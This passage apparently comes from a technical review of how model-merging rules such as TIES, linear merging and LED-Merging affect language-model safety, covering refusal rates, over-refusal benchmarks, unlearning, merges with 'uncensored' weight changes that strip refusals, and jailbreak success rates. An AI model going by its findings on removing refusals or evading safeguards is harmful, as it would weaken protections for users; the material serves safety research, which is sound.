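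Now suppose the starting model is the pretrained model, from before alignment. The aligned model and the fine-tuned model each supply a task vector. Take a single weight that alignment raised by a and that fine-tuning then moved back by d. The two entries are a and a − d. Ignoring trimming and setting λ = 1, TIES gives

$$m = \begin{cases} a - d/2 & \text{if } d < a \\ a & \text{if } a \le d < 2a \\ a - d & \text{if } d > 2a \end{cases}$$

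In the first case both entries are positive and TIES averages them. In the second, fine-tuning has pushed the weight below its pretrained value, but by less than alignment had raised it, so alignment wins the election and TIES restores its change in full. In the third, the fine-tuned entry is the larger one and TIES discards alignment's. With a = 0.4:

| d | Fine-tuned entry (a − d) | TIES | Plain average |
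|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

TIES therefore repairs moderate reversals better than an average does, but doesn't repair the largest ones at all. The switch is abrupt, with d = 0.79 giving 0.40 and d = 0.81 giving −0.41. If fine-tuning was light and d is below a at most weights, TIES gives nearly the same result as the plain average, so the choice of rule hardly matters.

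Linear merging also gives the user better control, because it yields a − λd and lowering λ undoes more of every reversal. In TIES, λ multiplies the whole merged vector, including alignment's contribution, so lowering it moves the model towards the pretrained one, which was not trained to refuse. Trimming is a further risk because, with k = 20, it deletes four fifths of the changes that made the model follow instructions. Where it deletes alignment's entry but not the fine-tuned one, the fine-tuned value enters the merged vector unchanged.

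TIES does have one advantage over a plain average for the new task, because it does not halve the surviving fine-tuning changes at weights that alignment left unchanged.

### Repairing only some layers

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) directly compared TIES with linear merging. Its method repairs only the layers of a LoRA adapter that seem to have moved away from safe behaviour, by merging them with a second adapter trained for safety.

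To find these layers, it first subtracts the unaligned base model's weights from the aligned model's, layer by layer. The difference V indicates the directions in which alignment moved the layer. The method then projects the fine-tuning update ΔW_f onto those directions and measures the cosine similarity between the update and its projection:

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad C = \frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}, \qquad \rho = \cos\left(\Delta W_f,\; C\,\Delta W_f\right)$$

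A low ρ means that the update points mostly away from the alignment directions. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, the method replaces the layer's update with a mixture of it and the safety adapter's update ΔW_s:

$$\Delta W_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Delta W_f + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta W_s$$

All other layers keep the fine-tuned update. The safety adapter is trained briefly on up to 2,500 examples, such as harmful requests paired with safe answers, and can be reused for any number of tasks. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with α at 0.7 or 0.8. At these settings the method merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapted layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

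Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K raised its rate of harmful answers on the DirectHarm benchmark from 11.3% to 28.3%. The repair reduced the rate to 8.8%, below that of the original model, while accuracy changed little, from 78.2% to 78.5%. Across all eight pairs of model and task, the repair never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

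They also tested a version of Farn and colleagues' whole-model merge, which did worse than in the original study. On Qwen2.5, it reduced GSM8K accuracy from 77.0% to 65.7% and harmful answers only from 22.1% to 17.7%. This version used a weight of 0.5, while Farn and colleagues chose λ by validation performance. That difference probably explains some of the lost accuracy.

An appendix repeats the layer-wise repair with TIES instead of the linear mixture. The first table gives the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm.

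| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Linear repair | TIES repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 | 8.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 | 9.1 | 13.8 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 | 8.2 | 15.8 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 | 8.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 | 10.1 | 15.5 |
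| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 14.4 |

The second gives accuracy on the task.

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | Linear repair | TIES repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 22.7 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 55.2 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 55.2 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 74.4 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 58.4 | 70.1 | 72.9 | 60.7 |
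| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 73.6 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 75.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 54.6 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 73.2 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |

TIES worked for Llama-2 on GSM8K, where it was safer than linear merging and almost as accurate. In the other seven cases, the model lost most or all of what it had learned from fine-tuning. TIES-merged models gave fewer harmful answers than the fine-tuned models in all eight cases, but more than the linearly merged models in six.

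In the seven failures, both accuracy and harmfulness ended up within 2.5 points of the original model's, which suggests that the merge removed nearly everything either adapter contributed. This explanation fits the figures better than the one Djuhera and colleagues suggest, which is that TIES fails to suppress harmful directions and may reinforce them.

One possible cause is trimming an adapter's two small matrices separately, as the plain TIES option in Hugging Face's PEFT library does. If each matrix keeps a fifth of its entries, and the two selections are independent, only about one in 25 of the terms in their product survives. The team used PEFT for another method in the study, but the appendix does not give the version of TIES it ran or the values of k and λ. A vanishing update also does not explain everything, because the layers that passed the safety test should have kept some of the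 new skill. The comparison is good evidence that linear merging is the safer default in this method, but weaker evidence about sign election, which may not have caused the problem.

### Diluting a harmful adapter

Zhou and Rodolà compared merging rules on a harder repair, where the fine-tuned skill is itself the problem. They mixed the bad-advice adapters with a benign one in varying proportions. When the benign adapter made up 10% of the mixture on Qwen2.5-14B, 85% of the broad misalignment remained after linear merging and 48% after TIES.

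TIES also erased more of the narrow behaviour that the adapter had been trained for, keeping 66% of it compared with 85% for linear merging. When the share of the benign adapter was raised to 20%, linear merging kept 55% of the broad misalignment and 70% of the narrow behaviour, close to the TIES results at 10%. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that TIES is more destructive overall and only somewhat more selective. Faster erasure is not in itself a benefit when a repair has to preserve a useful skill.

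The choice of adapter to merge with mattered far more than the merging rule. An equal mixture of two misaligned Qwen adapters, one medical and one financial, kept 95% of the broad misalignment, while an equal mixture with the benign adapter kept 1%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a strongly aligned adapter at its natural size removed both kinds of harm when it made up only 10% of the mixture.

Dilution can also make a general safety test misleading, because in nearly every comparison the broad misalignment faded before the narrow bad advice did. A merged model could pass the test and still give dangerous medical answers.

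### Merging for unlearning

TIES's best result as a repair method is in unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data, such as private records, from a trained model. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition entry that merged two adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. The team trained both adapters to forget the same documents, but with different settings, so that one forgot too much and the other too little.

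They measured the balance with a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess. The two adapters scored 0.022 and 0.818, and the TIES merge scored 0.501. On the competition's overall measure, where higher is better, the merge scored 0.806 in the team's own tests, compared with 0.481 and 0.504 for its two inputs. Linear merging scored 0.244, so far below both inputs that its settings may have been unsuitable, so the gap between the two methods probably overstates the advantage of TIES. The best k was 80, which trims much less than the default of 20.

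The entry came second of 26 but scored only 0.487 overall on the organisers' hidden data. Its score for the membership attack, where 1 is ideal, fell from 0.997 to 0.048, so the balance the team had found did not transfer. The merged model also tended to answer with strings of sixes, even when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. It scored 0.35 on 50 common-knowledge questions, down from 0.88 before unlearning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the training of the adapters, not the merge.

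TIES did worse than plain averaging when the aim was to remove a skill. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) fine-tuned an image classifier many times on the data to be forgotten, merged the resulting task vectors, and subtracted the result from the original model. With ViT-B/32, accuracy on the unwanted tasks fell to 22.5% after subtracting a plain average, but only to 26.2% after subtracting a TIES merge. Accuracy on everything else was about the same. Plain averaging also did better than TIES on two other classifiers.

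Their own rule did best, at 20.8%. It keeps a weight's change only if every task vector has the same sign there, and sets all other changes to zero. With 30 models, this changes fewer than a tenth of the weights. The comparison suggests that signs carry information in this setting, but that TIES uses it poorly. TIES picks a winning sign for every weight unless there is an exact tie, so a weight on which the models split almost evenly still gets a full-sized change.

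Sign election also has a practical drawback when people can ask for their data to be removed. After a plain sum of task vectors, a developer can remove one contributor's influence exactly by retraining that contributor's model and subtracting its task vector. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* that under TIES, each elected sign depends on all the models, so removing one can reverse signs throughout the network. The developer must therefore either store every task vector or retrain every remaining model. Kuo and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the signs at random before training and forcing each model to keep to them, so that removing a contributor requires retraining only that contributor's model. They used this method to merge up to 2,500 models.

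## Merging a safe model with specialist models

Developers also merge aligned models with specialist models for mathematics or code, hoping for one model that has the new skill and still refuses harmful requests. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* discusses a related case, in which the merged models follow potentially conflicting values. It states that resolving sign conflicts is particularly valuable there because it preserves "the dominant alignment signal" in each weight. For this claim it cites only the 2023 TIES paper, which did not measure refusals. The survey also warns that merged models may be easier to jailbreak than directly trained ones.

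When changes to a weight conflict in sign, TIES favors the larger one, so it preserves refusals only if alignment made the larger changes to the weights that refusals depend on.

### Large changes and important weights

In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the size of the change to a weight is a poor guide to whether that weight matters for safety, and that safety and other skills depend on many of the same weights, so their changes conflict. Their method has three steps: location, election and disjoint merging.

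Location scores every weight by its importance to a task, using example questions x with answers y:

$$I(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\theta \odot \nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(x)\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the model's error changes as a weight changes. Multiplying it by the weight (⊙ means entry by entry) estimates how much the error would change if that weight were set to zero. The method computes this score in both the starting model and the fine-tuned model and lists the highest-scoring weights in each.

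Election, which has nothing to do with signs here, keeps the weights that appear on both lists. The disjoint step then drops any weight elected for more than one task. What remains of each task vector goes back onto the starting model:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, m_i \odot \tau_i$$

where mᵢ is 1 at the weights that task i has kept and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose alignment raised a weight by 0.3 and mathematics training lowered it by 0.5. If both changes survive trimming, TIES keeps the −0.5. LED-Merging keeps the +0.3 if the weight matters only for safety, and leaves the weight at its starting value if the weight matters for both tasks. Unlike TIES, LED-Merging needs example data for every task and a way to compute gradients.

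Ma, Liu and colleagues merged aligned models with mathematics and code specialists built on the same pretrained model, so each merge had two or three task vectors. The table shows attack success rates in percent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Model Stock, another method that needs no data, sets its averaging weights from the geometry of the models.

| Merge | Aligned model alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | Model Stock | LED-Merging |
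|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, math | 21.50 | 26.50 | 35.75 | 36.00 | 21.00 |
| Llama-3, code | 21.50 | 38.00 | 45.00 | 17.25 | 14.75 |
| Llama-3, both | 21.50 | 32.00 | 41.25 | 23.25 | 20.75 |
| Mistral, math | 54.75 | 55.75 | 62.00 | not scored | 16.00 |
| Llama-2, math | 28.25 | 31.75 | 39.50 | 20.00 | 13.75 |
| Llama-2, code | 28.25 | 37.00 | 37.00 | not scored | 14.75 |
| Llama-2, both | 28.25 | 35.00 | 38.25 | not scored | 4.00 |

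TIES had a higher attack success rate than task arithmetic in six of the seven merges and the same rate in the other. On a second safety benchmark, SORRY-Bench, it was worse in all seven. The TIES merge on Mistral was less safe than both of its inputs, including the mathematics specialist, which scored 46.00 on its own.

Three of the Model Stock merges have no safety score because the models could no longer follow instructions. A model that produces gibberish gives few harmful answers, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety without a check on ability. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics.

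| Merge | Aligned model alone | Math specialist alone | Task arithmetic | TIES | LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, math | 81.05 | 79.00 | 54.59 | 55.37 | 49.89 |
| Llama-3, both | 81.05 | 79.00 | 13.12 | 53.01 | 52.39 |
| Mistral, math | 50.19 | 75.36 | 60.88 | 59.21 | 50.34 |
| Llama-2, math | 52.16 | 64.22 | 61.94 | 65.58 | 43.97 |
| Llama-2, both | 52.16 | 64.22 | 61.56 | 62.92 | 46.40 |

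In the three-way Llama-3 merge, TIES scored 53.01, while task arithmetic fell to 13.12. Much of that gap is probably due to how far task arithmetic moved the weights. The smallest λ in the search was 0.5, so with three task vectors it moved them at least 1.5 times as far as a plain average would. The resulting damage to the model may also have lowered task arithmetic's attack success rate in that merge.

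LED-Merging improved safety but lost mathematical skill. On Mistral, its merged model scored no higher on GSM8K than the aligned model alone, and on Llama-2 it scored lower. It did better with code. On Llama-3, it solved 47.2% of the problems in MBPP, a set of Python tasks, compared with 41.6% for TIES and 33.6% for the code specialist. But Model Stock, which uses no data, did about as well in that merge, with 47.0% on MBPP and an attack success rate of 17.25%.

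In an ablation on Mistral, the merged model without the disjoint step scored 72.93 on GSM8K, close to the specialist, but answered 63.00% of the harmful requests. With the step, it scored 50.34 and answered 16.00%. Dropping the shared weights therefore makes the model safer but removes most of the new skill. Ma, Liu and colleagues also found that, in most layers of the Llama-3 models, the top 20% of weights for safety overlapped substantially with the top 20% for mathematics or code. If safety and the new skill depend on the same weights, a merge that favours one of them at each weight cannot fully preserve both.

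These experiments are good evidence that TIES did not protect refusals in these merges, but weaker evidence about why. They do not isolate magnitude as the cause, because no version of LED-Merging ranked weights by the size of their change while leaving the other steps as they were. The team also ran the competing methods itself, and searched only k = 50, 70 and 90 for TIES, not the default of 20. LED-Merging had separate settings for safety and for each skill, which gave it more room for tuning.

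### When one change is much larger

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured the sizes directly. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harm and another to refuse jailbreak attempts. They then merged the two with equal weights.

| Model | Grading accuracy (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
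|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading specialist | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear merge | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES merge | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |

The TIES merge behaved almost exactly like the refusal specialist. In each layer, the refusal task vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector, and the merge kept the refusal vector's sign in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. The two vectors were nearly at right angles overall (cosine similarity 0.011), so opposing changes in the two models do not explain the loss of the grading skill.

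This is close to the case the survey describes, with two competing safety-related aims. TIES preserved the dominant signal, which meant losing the other. Refusal happened to have the larger task vector here, but in a merge with a heavily trained code specialist, the same rule could favour the specialist.

Linear merging also preserved little of the grading skill. Guessing among the four grades would score about 25% if the grades were equally common, and every merge scored well below that. Scores near zero suggest that the models were not giving grades, perhaps because they refused to answer. The test therefore does not show whether a model can no longer recognise harm or recognises it without reporting it.

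The refusal specialist had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading specialist on about 9,000. Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal specialist on 9,000 examples, which made large weight changes about 40 times rarer. The new TIES merge refused 69.2% of jailbreaks but still scored only 0.4% on grading, so matching the amount of data was not enough to preserve the grading skill. The team did not rescale the two task vectors to equal length, which would have tested the effect of magnitude more directly. They also tested only one pair of specialists, on a model with 1 billion parameters.

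### Adding sign election to other methods

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) test sign election more directly. They trained five copies each of two aligned models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on preference data for different combinations of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They then merged each model's five copies using a range of methods.

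On Llama-3, TIES had the smallest overall gain of any merging method, at 0.49% over the original model, compared with 2.83% for task arithmetic and 7.39% for plain averaging. On Mistral, TIES gained 0.99%, more than the 0.60% for task arithmetic. But the overall score combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. On Salad-Bench, the safety test, TIES scored below task arithmetic on both models, by 2.3 and 1.8 points.

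Yang and colleagues also ran DARE, DELLA and Breadcrumbs with and without TIES's sign election. DELLA is a version of DARE that tends to keep the larger entries, and Breadcrumbs removes both the largest and the smallest. OR-Bench tests whether a model answers harmless questions that look risky. Higher scores are better on both benchmarks.

| Model and method | Salad-Bench, no election | Salad-Bench, election | OR-Bench, no election | OR-Bench, election |
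|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, DARE | 91.85 | 92.16 | 38.80 | 36.88 |
| Llama-3, DELLA | 91.37 | 87.95 | 63.31 | 70.02 |
| Llama-3, Breadcrumbs | 91.60 | 90.00 | 44.85 | 58.52 |
| Mistral, DARE | 83.80 | 82.28 | 71.04 | 81.91 |
| Mistral, DELLA | 84.36 | 82.00 | 77.20 | 84.27 |
| Mistral, Breadcrumbs | 83.88 | 81.83 | 70.91 | 80.49 |

In five of the six pairs, sign election lowered the safety score and made the merged model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. The safety losses were small, at most 3.4 points. One possible reason, again, is that sign election can move the merged model further from the aligned starting model.

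In 2024, Zhao, Hu and colleagues compared their own method with several merging methods, including TIES, in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*. They reported that direct merging failed to resolve the conflict between improving safety and avoiding needless refusals.

### Adding one skill to an aligned model

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, ran a larger and more controlled comparison using their benchmark SkillSafe-Bench. They started with three aligned models and added to each either a mathematics skill or the weight changes of an "uncensored" model, one modified to remove its refusals. Using four merging methods and five values of λ, they produced 120 merges. The table gives the percentage of 400 HarmBench requests that the models answered harmfully at λ = 0.6.

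| Aligned model | Alone | Math, task arithmetic | Math, TIES | Uncensored, task arithmetic | Uncensored, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 46.0 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 | 65.0 | 63.7 | 59.0 | 59.3 |

The choice of merging method made almost no difference. Across the grid, the four methods stayed within 3.5 points of one another, and TIES was never more than 2.3 points from task arithmetic. The skill and the aligned model mattered far more. The uncensored changes made all three models less safe, while the mathematics skill made only Mistral less safe.

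The apparent safety gain from mathematics on Qwen and Llama is mostly due to scoring errors. Some HarmBench requests ask for copyrighted text, and the study's two automatic judges counted some answers as harmful even though HarmBench's own check showed that they did not reproduce the text word for word.

The close agreement between methods is little evidence for or against sign election. The study's merging formula and grid imply that each merge had only one task vector, the skill's, because the aligned model was the starting model. TIES therefore had no signs to elect and only trimmed and scaled that vector. In this case, a weighted average of the aligned model and the specialist is the same calculation as task arithmetic. If the study's linear merge was such an average, its results should have matched those of task arithmetic exactly. They differed by up to 2.6 points, more than TIES ever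 differed from task arithmetic.

Ma, Shi and colleagues used default trimming settings but did not state the value of k. If they kept the usual 20%, the largest fifth of the uncensored model's parameter changes removed refusals about as well as the full set did.

They also compared the directions of the weight changes. For each layer, they subtracted the weights of a model without refusals from those of the aligned model and took the main directions of the difference. About 99% of the uncensored task vector (by squared length) lay along these directions, compared with about 0.1% of the mathematics vector. The 99% figure is high partly because the two models without refusals were made in the same way.

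This is consistent with the overlap that Ma, Liu and colleagues found, because two task vectors can change the same weights and still be at right angles, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are.

Removing the part of the uncensored vector that lay along the safety directions lowered Qwen's rate from 46.0% to 18.2%, with no loss on GSM8K. The same correction did little with another model, which had lost its refusals through further training and whose task vector hardly overlapped with the safety directions. Merging that model into Qwen gave a rate of 47%, which the correction lowered only to 45%.

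### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

All the HarmBench figures above come from fixed prompts, which a tester sends once without adjusting them to the model. The repair studies by Farn and colleagues and by Djuhera and colleagues also used fixed prompts. Ma, Shi and colleagues tested some of their merges against adaptive attacks, which search for wording that works on a particular model. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the same 50 requests. The merges use task arithmetic at λ = 0.6.

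| Model | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, alone | 24 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with math | 10 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, alone | 20 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with math | 6 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, alone | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B with math | 64 | 54 |

Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on fixed prompts, but the attack worked much better on Qwen. With only 50 requests, each figure is imprecise. The 28% for the Qwen merge, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42%. The difference was clearer in a second test, where published jailbreak prompts succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against the Qwen mathematics merges and on 22% to 24% against the Llama ones.

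The same test on three more models gave equally mixed results, and refusing the fixed harmful requests did not predict resistance to jailbreaks. A mathematics merge built on Gemma-2-9B answered only 2% of the fixed requests, the lowest rate of the six models, but 60% of those in the jailbreak test. A merge built on Phi-4-mini answered 14% in both tests.

Most of this weakness existed before merging. Gemma-2-9B scored 64% on the jailbreak test before any merge, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 76%. Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception, since its score rose from 54% to 70% when it gained the mathematics skill. To learn how a merge affected safety, a developer therefore needs to attack the aligned model as well as the merged one.

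The tabulated attack results cover only task arithmetic. TIES merges scored nearly the same as task arithmetic merges on fixed prompts, but that is weak evidence about how well they would resist attacks, because Qwen and Llama also scored similarly on fixed prompts.
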